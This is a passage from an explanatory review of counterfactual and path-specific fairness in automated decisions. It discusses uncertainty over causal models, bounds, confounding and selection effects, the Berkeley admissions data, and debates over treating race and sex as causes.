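average prediction loss + λ × (average unfairness in model 1 + … + average unfairness in model m).

A person's unfairness in a model is max{0, |change in her prediction| − ε}, so a change of up to ε adds no penalty, and beyond that the penalty grows with the change. For a non-deterministic model, the computer averages this quantity over several draws of her background variables. The number λ sets the weight given to unfairness. A large λ enforces the condition but reduces accuracy, so the analyst looks for the smallest λ that still enforces it. The school needs the causal models only to train the predictor, which can then score applicants directly from their records.

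This relaxation helps little in the coin example. The two models link the four values of f in a ring, and neighbouring values may differ by at most ε. The values for a pass and a fail in the same group are two steps apart, so they may differ by at most 2ε. If ε is five points out of 100, a pass can be worth at most ten points more than a fail.

One could instead give each model a probability, find the best fair predictor for each, and average the predictions. Russell and colleagues rejected this because the average may be unfair in one, several or even all of the models, and because a regulator may want a limit on the worst case. The coin example shows the first problem. In model 1, X is a fair predictor. In model 2, U is a fair predictor, and it equals X when A = 0 and 1 − X when A = 1. The average of X and U gives a score of 1 to an applicant with A = 0 who passed. If A had been 1, her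 score would have been 0.5 under either model. Changing A shifts every applicant's score by one half in both models, even though X and U are each perfectly fair in their own model.

They tested their method on two data sets, with two causal models for each. For the law-school survey, they used the additive model and the hidden-knowledge model from the original study, and compared only Black and white students. For each choice of ε and δ, they took the smallest λ for which the condition held for 95 per cent of individuals in both models. This is weaker than the definition, which requires the condition to hold for everyone, so one student in twenty may still face a larger change. As they lowered ε, the predictor became fairer but less accurate, moving from the unconstrained predictor towards the constant one. Changing δ also shifted this trade-off.

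The second data set contains defendants in Broward County, Florida, whose records the news organisation ProPublica published in its investigation of COMPAS. The task was to predict reoffending from race, age, the charge, earlier offences and the COMPAS score itself. Both causal models include hidden variables for juvenile and adult criminality, but they differ in whether the charge and earlier offences affect the COMPAS score directly. With a small δ, a linear predictor and a neural network both did much better than a constant predictor, and they approached the accuracy of the unconstrained predictors as ε grew. With a larger δ, the neural network gained more accuracy from the looser constraint, until the linear predictor caught up at around ε = 0.13 and δ = 0.5. A δ of 0.5 gives only a weak guarantee, since each prediction may then change by more than ε with probability one half.

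### Where the candidate models come from

The two COMPAS models differ by only a few arrows, so the experiment shows that a predictor can be nearly fair under two similar models. One NIPS reviewer of *When Worlds Collide* wanted many more models, because the results could depend heavily on how each model represents its hidden variables. Another asked how to weigh the models against each other.

A third reviewer asked where the list of models would come from. Russell and colleagues replied that it could come from experts or from algorithms such as PC and FCI, which infer causal arrows from patterns of statistical independence. The reviewer found this misleading because such algorithms almost never identify a single graph, and even a single graph would lack the equations and distributions that Pearl's three steps require.

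The coin example gives another reason for caution. Group and test result are statistically independent there, so these algorithms would draw no arrow from A to X, and the school would conclude that Ŷ = X is fair. But the algorithms assume that independence does not result from causal effects that cancel out, as it does in model 2. The data would seem to support model 1 only because this assumption rules out model 2.

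If the models come from experts, someone has to combine them. Zennaro and Ivanovska (2018), in *Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation*, treat each possible arrow as a question on which the experts vote. They start from Bradley, Dietrich and List's theorem that, with three or more variables, no voting rule can meet four conditions at once: accept any graphs without cycles, always produce a graph without cycles, decide each arrow only by the votes on that arrow and without favouring yes or no, and not simply copy one expert.

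Majority voting can combine acyclic graphs into a cyclic one. Suppose one expert believes X → Y → Z, a second Y → Z → X, and a third Z → X → Y. Each of the arrows X → Y, Y → Z and Z → X then has two votes out of three, so the majority's graph is a cycle. Zennaro and Ivanovska gave up the third condition. Their procedure considers arrows in order of distance from the predictor and leaves out any that would close a cycle.

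They illustrate the remaining choice with the example of a department that selects PhD students and wants to treat gender as protected. Two professors, Alice and Bob, agree that gender affects work experience. Only Alice believes that gender also affects which university department a candidate came from, and through it the final mark. The pooled graph keeps an arrow only if both professors include it. If the head of department first removes every feature that either professor considers a descendant of gender, and then pools the graphs, the predictor can use only the cover letter. If the head pools first and then removes descendants, Alice's arrow from gender to university department is dropped, so the predictor can also use the department and the mark.

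The first order gives a predictor that is fair in both professors' models, but a single mistaken expert can eliminate most of the inputs. The second keeps more information but guarantees fairness only in the pooled model, so if Alice is right, the predictor uses two descendants of gender. *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (Zennaro and Ivanovska, 2018), a follow-up paper, adds a second stage that simulates the experts' models and pools their predictions. The order of the steps still matters there, and the choice of order depends on whether the department worries more about missing discrimination or about losing useful information.

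### Bounds on the answer

An analyst may trust a causal graph without trusting any particular equations. A quantity is identifiable if the graph and the data are enough to determine its value. In *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019) assumed independent background variables and studied the chance of a favourable prediction that a person would have had if she had belonged to another group. They proved that this chance is unidentifiable exactly when her description includes a feature that her group affects and that in turn affects the prediction.

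The test result in the coin example is such a feature. If the description includes the fact that the applicant passed, answering the question requires knowing how an applicant's result in one world relates to their result in the other, and nobody observes both. If the description leaves out the test result, the question is only about the average over everyone who fits the description, which can be estimated from the data. The data therefore constrain the answer less as the question becomes more specific to one individual.

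When the data cannot determine the counterfactual answer, Wu, Zhang and Wu calculate a range for it by giving the unknown feature its most and least favourable values. Suppose a school admits 80 per cent of applicants who pass a test and 30 per cent of those who fail, choosing at random within each category. If an applicant who passed had belonged to the other group, she might have passed or failed, so her chance of admission would have been between 30 and 80 per cent.

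This range is wider than necessary because it was calculated without considering how many people pass. If 90 per cent of each group passes, at most one in nine of those who passed would have failed had they been in the other group, which raises the lower limit from 30 to about 74 per cent.

They also used the bounds to repair unfair predictors. Their procedure changes some decisions at random, in the way that reduces accuracy least while keeping the whole range of possible effects within 0.05 of zero. They tested it on 100,000 simulated records, for which they knew the true model. With logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, the repaired predictor was right 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 56.6 per cent for a predictor that used only non-descendants. The additive-error method from the original paper failed on these data because additive equations do not suit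 variables with only two values. For one of the four types of person they examined, changing the group always reversed the method's decision.

*PC-Fairness* (2019) extended this approach to effects along chosen causal routes. *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs* (Su, Tan and colleagues, 2026) extended it to cases where the analyst does not know the direction of every arrow. Several graphs then imply the same pattern of independence, and their number can grow extremely fast with the number of variables. Su and colleagues showed that it is enough to consider the possible sets of descendants of A, which depend only on the part of the graph around A, and to guard against the worst case.

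On COMPAS data, Su and colleagues' method lowered a measure of unfairness from 0.232 to 0.048, while accuracy fell from 68.3 to 65.2 per cent. A predictor that used only non-descendants had an accuracy of 61.4 per cent. Nobody knows the true causal graph for these defendants, so Su and colleagues drew one at random from the graphs that fitted the data and treated it as the true one. The test shows that the method works when the true graph is among the candidates.

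Both methods assume that no hidden variable affects two of the recorded ones. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) drops this assumption. Its method starts with FCI, which allows for hidden common causes, and discards graphs that contradict background knowledge. It then samples many complete models that could have produced the data, calculates the quantity of interest in each, and reports the interval that contains 95 per cent of the results. When all the recorded variables have finitely many values, the sampler can limit the hidden ones to finitely many values without excluding any possible answer. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the intervals contained the true values. No amount of data can distinguish between some of the sampled models, so the ends of an interval depend partly on how the method draws its samples.

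Rho and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS scores, counting scores above 5 out of 10 as high. They distinguished direct effects of a protected attribute, indirect effects through the charge and prior record, and spurious effects, which are associations due to common causes. For race, the spurious effect was between 0.235 and 0.277. They interpreted this as meaning that a defendant who is not African-American would have been about 23 to 27 percentage points more likely to receive a high score if they had been African-American.

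Their causal graph does not support this interpretation. In the graph, race is associated with the prior record only through hidden common causes, so changing a defendant's race would change neither the record nor the score. The spurious effect therefore equals the observed difference between the two groups of defendants, which was 25.4 points. For the same reason, Rho and colleagues found that COMPAS satisfies the 2017 definition with respect to race. That finding follows from the graph alone. If the graph had included an arrow from race to the prior record, it would not have determined whether COMPAS satisfies the definition.

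For age, where the graph does allow effects, the intervals were wide. The direct effect of being over 30 instead of under 30 was between −0.235 and 0.001, which leaves its direction uncertain. The interval for the spurious effect was more than 0.4 wide. Among defendants under 30 with more than two prior offences and a felony charge, the effect under the 2017 definition was between 0.012 and 0.254. Being older would therefore have made a high score more likely for these defendants, even though the direct effect of age appears to be negative.

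### Unmeasured common causes

An analyst can use sensitivity analysis to find how wrong a chosen model would have to be before its guarantee fails, instead of calculating every answer that the data allow. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) presents a version for additive models.

In two models of the law-school data, race affects college grades and entrance-test scores, and grades also affect test scores. Model A, the analyst's guess, treats the error terms in the equations for grades and test scores as independent, while model B lets them be correlated, as they would be if something unmeasured, such as help from parents, improved both. The analyst builds a fair predictor with model A, uses model B to generate the record each student would have had in the other racial group, and applies the predictor to that record.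 The average squared change in the predictions measures the unfairness. The analyst repeats this for stronger correlations, up to a limit that experts consider plausible. With more than two features, an algorithm searches for the combination of correlations within the limit that produces the most unfairness.

A linear example shows that such correlations need not do any harm. Let G be grades and L the test result, with error terms e₁ and e₂ that are independent of A but share a common part:

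G = A + e₁  
L = G + e₂, where e₂ = 0.5e₁ + v.

An analyst who wrongly assumes independent errors will fit L = 1.5G − 0.5A + v and overestimate the effect of grades on the test. But the analyst's remainders, e₁ and v, do not depend on A, so a predictor that uses them is still counterfactually fair.

Any unfairness that Kilbertus and colleagues measured must therefore come from non-linear terms or from the fitting procedure. In the law-school data, unfairness rose quickly as the correlation moved away from zero, changed slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. They suspected that a slight misfit of the model caused the first rise and numerical instability caused the second. They found a similar pattern when they used data from a survey of British National Health Service staff to predict health from race and three kinds of satisfaction at work.

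In both data sets, the unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary predictors. This comparison is less informative than it looks because, for the ordinary predictors, Kilbertus and colleagues measured how far the predictions were from the fair predictor's, not how much they would change with a person's race.

The correlations in this analysis link the features' error terms only to each other. In the linear example, the predictor stayed fair because the error terms were independent of A, so a link between A and the background variables is the more serious threat. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) derives bounds on direct, indirect and spurious effects when hidden causes may have a limited influence.

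### How selection ties group membership to the background variables

In the law-school survey, such a link can arise if women needed more talent than men to get into the data. Fawkes and colleagues worked out exactly when this happens. They began with a whole population, in which they treated sex at birth as random, and asked what remains of this randomness among the people who end up in a data set.

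If a model has independent background variables and nothing in it causes A, it implies that X_{A←a} is independent of A. The law-school study made this assumption about male and female students. Researchers normally expect this property, called ignorability, only in randomized trials. Fawkes and colleagues proved that a model of this kind can correctly describe the selected people's counterfactual versions only if ignorability still holds after selection.

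This requires that a person's chance of getting into the data, divided by the average chance in her group, be the same as it would be if she belonged to the other group. Suppose that half of all women and half of all men have high talent, and that 40 per cent of high-talent men and 20 per cent of other men apply to law school. If 20 per cent of high-talent women and 10 per cent of other women apply, two thirds of the applicants of each sex have high talent, so talent remains independent of sex. If the women's rates are 20 and 5 per cent, four fifths of the female applicants have high talent, compared with two thirds of the male ones.

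Data can show that the rule fails. Fawkes and colleagues considered Adult, a widely used set of census records for predicting income. Women enter it at about 0.48 times the rate of men. Under the rule, a woman's chance of inclusion would be about 0.48 times the chance she would have had as a man, and so at most about 0.48. But the data set includes everyone in the census who worked a positive number of hours, earned more than 100 dollars and met a few similar conditions, so a woman who meets these conditions has a chance of 1. Therefore, no model with independent background variables can correctly describe these people's counterfactual versions.

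Wu, Zhang and Wu tested their bounds on the Adult dataset with sex as the protected attribute, as did Su and colleagues. Both sets of bounds cover uncertainty about the equations, and Su and colleagues' also cover uncertainty about the arrows. But both rely on the independence that fails here, so the true effect may lie outside them.

Passing this check would not show that a model is right. To keep the independence assumption, an analyst has to argue that the data cover the whole population, that selection was unrelated to the relevant features, or that the effects of selection happen to cancel. None of these is plausible for law-school applicants. Dropping the assumption is difficult because the selected records do not show how the background variables depend on A. Specifying that dependence requires more data or assumptions, and the choice may change which predictors count as fair.

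Fawkes and colleagues also considered whether the usual models might correctly answer a different question. One could ask what an applicant would have been like if she had been born a man and had still applied, but no one can tell which applicants would have applied in both worlds. One could instead imagine that her sex changed at the moment she applied. Her grades and test result would already be fixed by then, so the school should change only the entry for sex in her file.

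### Dawid's objection to quantities that span two worlds

All these methods assume that the applicant's result in the other world has a value, or at least a probability, even if it is hard to find out. In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (2000), the statistician Philip Dawid pointed out that nobody can observe such quantities or test the assumptions a model makes about them, although the model's conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He considered counterfactuals unnecessary and potentially misleading for working out the likely effects of an action.

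Someone choosing the treatment with the best chance of survival needs to know how likely patients are to survive under each treatment, but not whether the same patients would survive under both. In the earlier example, two groups of patients have the same survival rates, but the treatment kills some people in one group and nobody in the other. A new patient who wants to survive would make the same choice in either group. Pearl and others have proposed basing treatment decisions on the difference between such groups. Dawid (2023) called this approach "dangerously misguided" in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*.

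Defenders of counterfactual fairness can reply that the applicant is asking about her own case rather than choosing between treatments, and equal averages do not answer her question. In the coin example, the average admission rate is the same whichever group people are assigned to, even if changing the assignment would have reversed every decision. Su and colleagues argue more generally that a guarantee for individuals requires reasoning about both worlds together.

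This reply explains why an applicant might care about a quantity that spans two worlds, but not how anyone could measure it. Russell and colleagues, citing Dawid, acknowledged that such quantities require partly untestable assumptions. If one auditor accepts model 1 of the coin example and another accepts model 2, the first will judge the school's decisions fair to every applicant and the second will judge them unfair to every applicant. No further data about applicants or experiments on them could give either auditor a reason to change their mind.

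## 2017 to 2019: which effects of group membership count as unfair

Two auditors who agree on every equation in a causal model can still disagree about whether a decision is fair, because they may differ on which effects of group membership are unfair. The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted about 44 per cent of the 8,442 men who applied and about 35 per cent of the 4,321 women. In 1975, the statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues examined the records and found that the gap disappeared when they compared men and women who had applied to the same department. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

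The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a page of course notes, gives the figures for the six largest departments:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |

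Together, these departments admitted 44.5 per cent of the men and 30.3 per cent of the women. Suppose that sex influences the choice of department and that no hidden factor connects sex, department and admission. If the women had been men but had still applied to the same departments, and had been admitted at the men's rates there, 30.3 per cent would have got in, the same as before. If their choice of department had also changed to match the men's, 44.5 per cent would have got in. The 2017 definition uses the second figure, because department is a descendant of sex, and so it counts these admissions as unfair.

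In their supplement, Kusner and colleagues judged the higher rejection rate among women acceptable, provided that applicants controlled their choice of department. In that case, they argued, free will "overrides whatever possible cultural background conditions" led to the choice. Bickel and his colleagues also cleared the admissions committees, but they did not think the choice was entirely free, because they concluded that upbringing and schooling had steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields.

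### Changing sex along some paths only

Path-specific fairness requires a decision to stay the same when a person's group is changed only along the causal paths that count as unfair. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), a paper better known for its results on the drawbacks of such rules, gives the general procedure. The analyst goes through the variables in causal order, using the new group along the unfair paths and the actual group along all the others. If every path counts as unfair, the requirement is ordinary counterfactual fairness.

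For a small example, let A = 1 for men and 0 for women, and let D be the number of places that an applicant's chosen department has for every ten applicants. Men tend to choose departments with two more places, and committees have favoured men by five percentage points within each department:

D = 2A + U  
Chance of admission = 5A + 10D.

A woman with U = 3 applies to a department with D = 3 and has a 30 per cent chance. As a man, she would have had D = 5 and a 55 per cent chance. Of the 25 extra percentage points, 5 come from the direct path and 20 come through the department, because D rises by 2 and each unit adds 10 points. Pearl (2011), in *The Causal Mediation Formula*, warns that this addition works only in linear models.

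Suppose the university wants to score applicants automatically. The table shows this woman's score under three rules, and what it becomes if her sex changes along both paths or only one.

| Scoring rule | Actual score | Both paths | Direct path only | Department path only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5A + 10D | 30 | 55 | 35 | 50 |
| 10D | 30 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| 10D − 20A | 30 | 30 | 10 | 50 |

The first rule copies the committees and fails every test. The second passes if only the direct path is unfair and fails if both paths are. The third equals 10U, so it satisfies the 2017 definition, but it fails if only the direct path is unfair. A man who applied to the same department as this woman would score 10 instead of 30, because the rule counts two of his department's three places as an effect of his sex. People who agree on both equations and every number in the table can still disagree about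 whether this is fair. Someone who thinks applicants choose their departments freely will call it discrimination against men, while someone who thinks women's upbringing narrowed their choices will call it a proper allowance.

Kusner and colleagues' own path-dependent definition holds some features at their actual values. Let F be the features that lie on no unfair path. A predictor is fair if

P(Ŷ_{A←a, F←f}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′, F←f}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

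for every y and a′, where f is the person's actual record on those features. If only the direct path is unfair, F contains the department, so the university may use it freely.

### Resolving variables and proxies

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) asked analysts to label variables instead of paths. They call a variable resolving if the protected attribute, A, influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A predictor shows unresolved discrimination if a path from A reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. If department is resolving, the rule 10D is acceptable, but the other two rules in the table are not, because A enters them directly. Kilbertus and colleagues describe this as a sceptic's view, in which every path is suspect until a resolving variable justifies it.

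They also defined a more lenient, "benevolent" view, which allows every path except those through a proxy. A proxy is a descendant of A, such as a name or the languages spoken at home, that is closely associated with A and that we think should not affect the prediction. A predictor is free of proxy discrimination if, for all values p and p′ of the proxy P,

P(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = P(Ŷ | do(P = p′)).

This is practical because it doesn't require anyone to imagine an intervention on race or sex itself. Suppose a feature X depends on the protected attribute A and the proxy P, so that X = αA + βP + N, where N is noise. The predictor X − βP meets the criterion because changes in P cancel out. But it still contains αA, so people's scores still depend on their group through every route that nobody has labelled a proxy.

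Removing unresolved discrimination can require the university to know the protected attribute A. If E is a resolving variable and a feature X = αA + βE + N, the university can subtract αA from X and keep the rest. If it doesn't know A, it has to drop X entirely, and so also loses the influence of A through E, which it was allowed to use.

The strictness of the sceptic's test depends on which features the university labels as resolving. If it labels every feature as resolving, the test forbids only the direct use of A, which is fairness through unawareness, the weakest standard. If it labels none as resolving, no path may lead from A to the prediction, which is the condition in Lemma 1. Statistical tests cannot replace the labels or the causal graph. Kilbertus and colleagues returned to the two worlds of Hardt, Price and Srebro, in which the same joint distribution arises in different ways.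 They proved that the best predictor can show unresolved discrimination in one world but not the other, even when the resolving variables are the same in both.

### Limiting the unfair effect or correcting the record

Once someone has chosen the unfair paths, the analyst still has to build a predictor that ignores them. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) limit the average effect along those paths. The analyst chooses a tolerated range for the effect, then fits the model that best explains the data while staying within that range. Nabi and Shpitser think of the result as the "fair world" closest to ours.

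Their example is an agency that hires construction workers. They thought it wrong for gender to affect hiring directly or through the number of an applicant's children, but reasonable for it to do so through a test of physical strength. For an accountant's job, the path through the strength test would be unfair as well. (The formula printed for this example measures the effect through the strength test, the one path that the text accepts. The limit should apply to the others.)

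Nabi and Shpitser also applied the method to the COMPAS data, treating the direct effect of race on predicted reoffending as unfair and the path through prior convictions as fair. In an ordinary model, the predicted odds of reoffending would be 1.3 times as high if a white defendant were African-American. Limiting this ratio to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8 to 66.4 per cent, while leaving race out reduced it to 64.0 per cent. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the path through convictions is fair, which they made only for illustration. If police arrest African-Americans more readily for the same conduct, some of the discrimination acts through prior convictions, and the method does not correct it.

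A new applicant comes from the actual world, not the fair one, so her record already contains unfair effects. Nabi and Shpitser therefore average over the affected features instead of using her own values, which can discard most of the information in her record. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) report that accuracy fell from 82 to 72 per cent on the Adult census records. The task there is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the unfair paths are the direct one from sex and those through marital status. Always predicting a low income would have been more accurate, since about three quarters of the people in these data earn less than $50,000.

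Chiappa and Gillam's alternative is to correct each person's features, removing only the part that arrived by an unfair path. (Chiappa published a later version alone in 2019.) Suppose that sex affects M unfairly, and affects L both fairly, by a direct arrow, and unfairly, through M:

M = 2A + e₁  
L = A + 3M + e₂.

For a person with A = 1, the corrected M is M − 2. The corrected L is L − 6, which removes the 3 × 2 points that came through M but keeps the one point that came directly from sex. The error terms e₁ and e₂ also stay, so the prediction still uses what is particular to this person. Kusner and colleagues' path-dependent definition cannot separate the effect through M from the direct effect. Because L lies on an unfair path, it changes by the full seven points instead of six. Loftus and colleagues later avoided this problem by marking which individual arrows carry the altered value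 of A.

The correction applies to each individual, unlike a limit on an average effect, but it depends on having the right equations. If the true effect of sex on M is not linear, the remainder e₁ includes the part that the linear equation misses and is no longer independent of sex. Chiappa and Gillam therefore replaced the remainders with hidden variables and penalised any association between these and sex. On the Adult data, accuracy was still 79.4 per cent after 15,000 training steps but fell to that of a trivial classifier after 20,000. On a version of the Berkeley data to which they had added direct discrimination against women, their method reached 67.1 per cent accuracy, close to the 67.9 per cent achievable using department alone.

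### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) divided the whole gap between two groups into three parts, in what *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) presents as the causal explanation formula. Let y stand for admission, and let the subscripts m and f show how committees treat an applicant, as a man or as a woman. W_m is the department that the applicant would choose as a man. For the men in the data, the three effects are

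Spurious = P(y_f | m) − P(y | f)  
Indirect = P(y_{f, W_m} | m) − P(y_f | m)  
Direct = P(y_{f, W_m} | m) − P(y | m),

and the gap P(y | m) − P(y | f) equals spurious + indirect − direct.

In the table for the six departments, 44.5 per cent of men and 30.3 per cent of women were admitted. If nothing influences both sex and admission, the spurious effect is zero, and 30.3 per cent of the men would have got in had they been women. If the men had kept their departments but had met the women's admission rates, 51.5 per cent would have got in. The men therefore gained 51.5 − 30.3 = 21.2 points from their choice of departments (the indirect effect) and lost 51.5 − 44.5 = 7 points because committees treated them as men (the direct effect). The difference is the actual gap of 14.2 points.

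For the women, the same calculation gives a direct effect of zero and attributes the whole gap to departments. The results differ because department A, which admitted women at a much higher rate than men, received 825 applications from men and only 108 from women. The University of Pennsylvania notes weight each department by its total number of applicants, which gives admission rates of 39 per cent for men and 43 per cent for women. So even the size of the direct effect depends on whose choice of departments the analyst holds fixed.

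All these figures also assume that department and admission have no unrecorded common cause. If an applicant's state of residence affected both, equal admission rates within departments could conceal discrimination. Nabi and Shpitser recommend handling such cases by measuring the missing variable, calculating bounds on the unfair effect, or limiting a larger effect that includes it. The last option works only if the effects along all the included paths have the same sign. They reject the shortcut of deleting arrows until the effect can be calculated, calling it "redefining success".

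The spurious part consists of associations that the protected attribute does not cause. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) points out that causal definitions usually permit these. A school could therefore satisfy counterfactual fairness while its scores still reflected, for example, a family history that influenced both an applicant's recorded race and her schooling. Zhang and Bareinboim's formula at least measures this part.

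Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim developed the scheme in *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022). Their standard fairness model, which *Fair Enough?* (2023) summarises, has only four kinds of variable: the protected attribute, the outcome, the mediators between them, and other variables that may be associated with the protected attribute but are not its effects. They object that counterfactual fairness considers only the total effect, which can be zero even when its parts are not. In their example, women do their jobs better than men, but direct discrimination in favour of men cancels the advantage, so the total effect of sex is zero.

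This is a serious objection if better performance deserves its reward. But the rule 10D − 20A also has a direct effect and a mediated effect that cancel, and a defender of the 2017 definition would say that its direct effect makes up for an unfair disadvantage. Whether the direct effect is a remedy or hidden discrimination depends on whether the mediated effect was fair, which cannot be determined from the arithmetic. Treating all mediated effects alike does not help either. The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) notes that the indirect effect does not separate fair influences from unfair ones. In the construction example, the indirect effect would combine the influence of the strength test with that of the number of children.

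### Who should choose the paths

Most papers in this literature take the list of unfair paths as given. Nabi and Shpitser call the choice "domain specific". *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018), which extends their method to sequences of decisions, works with any list whose effects can be identified from the data, and does not argue for one. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) leaves the choice to ethical standards and context. The sampling method that Rho and colleagues published in 2025 can bound any counterfactual probability, but the user has to specify which one matters.

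There is a good case for this division of labour, because statisticians have no special authority on whether an employer may require physical strength, and a legislature can settle that question without understanding a causal model. Courts already make such judgements. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma for better-paid jobs, because the requirement disproportionately excluded Black workers and the business did not need it. In causal terms, the court declared the path from race through education to employment unfair. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* adds that causal language can make value judgements more explicit. For example, two people who disagree about rule 10D can at least see that they disagree about the arrow from sex to department, not about how committees treat applicants.

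One objection is that the verdict depends almost entirely on the choice of paths. The same university, with the same data and equations, can pass or fail depending on one label, and if its own modellers assign the labels, they have a reason to call every useful feature resolving. This objection is weaker when a legislature or regulator makes the choice in advance, but the political dispute about discrimination then becomes a dispute about which features to label as resolving.

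An arrow may also stand for several processes that should be judged differently. Women at Berkeley may have preferred certain subjects, or they may have avoided departments that had hostile advertising, had a record of treating women badly or paid them less. Each of these would produce an arrow from sex to department and could produce the same admission figures. A modeller could split the arrow by recording why people applied where they did, but the 1973 data do not include those reasons. Some critics argue that the choice of department is part of what sex means socially, not an effect of it.

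Whether an effect counts as unfair may also depend on whose conduct is being judged. An admissions committee can reasonably say that it did not choose its applicants' departments, but the university that funds those departments cannot use the same defence. The admissions table could look the same even if the university had cut places in subjects that attracted women. A model whose variables describe individual applicants does not represent such a policy, so someone could label all its paths without deciding whether the policy was fair.

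## From 1986 to language models: changing a person's group, or only how it is perceived

Every causal diagram in the dispute over pathways has an arrow leaving the protected attribute, such as the one from sex to choice of department at Berkeley. The statistician Paul Holland thought such arrows were meaningless. In his 1986 article, he counted something as a cause only if an experimenter could, at least in principle, use it as a treatment. He and Donald Rubin, another statistician, summed up this rule as "no causation without manipulation". If they were right, it makes no sense to ask how a law-school applicant would have scored had she been of another race. Many researchers have therefore turned to manipulating how her race appears to the people or software judging her.

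### Why Holland excluded race and sex

Holland compared several explanations of why a student did well in an exam. One was that her teacher had coached her. The teacher could have withheld the coaching, so this explanation implies a definite comparison between the same student with and without it. Another was that she did well because she is a woman. Her sex is an attribute, not something anyone could have given her or withheld, and Holland argued that an attribute can change only if the unit changes and is no longer the same unit. On his reading, the second explanation means only that women tend to do better in the exam than men.

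Holland's formula for an effect, Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u), needs a value for both terms. For an attribute A, Holland accepted a value Yₐ(u) only for units that actually have A = a, so the term for any other group is undefined, not just unobservable. On this view, the 2017 definition of counterfactual fairness would also be undefined, because its right-hand side is the prediction that a person in group a would receive in group a′.

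The phrase "in principle" keeps the restriction from being absurd. No ethics board would let a researcher make people smoke, but anyone can describe the experiment, so smoking can still count as a cause. The legal scholar James Greiner doubted that the motto explains even this case. In *Causation and Manipulation*, he asked whether anyone had bothered to work out which manipulation would make people smoke. The choice of manipulation hardly seems to matter, since smokers get lung cancer more often however they came to smoke.

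Holland's rule also excludes causal claims that few people would give up. He objected to the hypothesis that pupils' achievement affects which secondary school they choose, because achievement is an attribute of a pupil. He was unsure whether studying for an exam could count as a cause, since one can stop a student from studying but cannot easily make her study.

### An intervention on race as shorthand

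The economist James Heckman replied that Holland had confused defining an effect with estimating it. An effect can be defined in theory even without the data to estimate it. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), Pearl complained that the motto had become a dogma, with a cultural prohibition on calling race or sex a cause. In a structural causal model, A is a cause if other variables respond to it, whether or not anyone could change it.

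Kusner and colleagues relied on "Race and Sex Are Causes", a 2014 defence by Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour. They regarded race and sex as single variables that stand for complex events. An idealised intervention on race is then shorthand for several narrower interventions, each of which may be feasible although nobody could carry them all out together. For example, one might change an applicant's school, her neighbourhood or the name on her form. Kusner and colleagues argued that unfairness is real because plausible causal chains lead from race to the outcome, even if nobody can manipulate the whole chain.

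This answers Holland, but the shorthand is clear only if we know which changes it stands for. Suppose better schools add two points to a test result and greater family wealth adds one more. If the intervention on race covers schooling alone, an applicant from the favoured group who scored 5 would have scored 3 in the other group. If it also covers wealth, she would have scored 2. Both interventions are conceivable, so the motto does not rule out either. The analyst chooses between them by writing 2A or 3A in the equation for the test result.

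Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, argues that when people say nobody can manipulate race, the trouble is often that there are too many possible interventions. A researcher could change someone's appearance, how others in one setting see her, or whether she lives in a society with racial disparities at all. Different interventions on smoking have much the same result, as Greiner noticed, but different interventions on race do not, so a researcher has to say which one is meant and why it bears on discrimination. Philosophers have imagined changing the genes of a fetus so that the child grows up as a member of another race. Someone who failed to get a job last week is not asking about that intervention, because with a different life behind her she might never have applied.

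### From race to perceived race

In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, Greiner and Rubin (2011) proposed the most influential way of choosing one intervention, using studies of race in death-penalty decisions as examples. Their proposal is consistent with Holland's motto, which Rubin co-authored. A researcher asks what an employer would do if they perceived an applicant as a member of another race, rather than what would happen if the applicant were of another race. The unit of the experiment is the employer, and the treatment is the employer's perception, which a researcher can change with a different name or photograph.

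The treatment begins when the decision-maker first perceives the person's race. The researcher can hold fixed everything that happened earlier, including her schooling and work record, but anything later may be a consequence of the treatment. This matters in disputes over traffic stops, such as a case that the US Department of Justice brought against a sheriff in Alamance County, North Carolina. The department's expert analysed 20,059 records of stops, and the judge objected that the analysis did not account for how drivers had behaved towards the police. But the officers had already seen the drivers when that behaviour occurred, and a driver may be curt because an officer was rude first. Adjusting for behaviour after the stop could therefore remove part of the discrimination that the expert was trying to measure.

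Four years before the joint paper, Greiner had argued in *Timing Is Everything* that this approach works only if we are willing to excuse the decision-maker from responsibility for whatever happened before the moment of perception. He thought that we usually are in hiring, since we do not blame an employer for the schools its applicants went to. He gave university sport as a counterexample. A university might truthfully say that it spends less on women's teams because its female students are less interested in sport, but we may still refuse to take that lack of interest as given, because earlier stereotyping probably shaped it.

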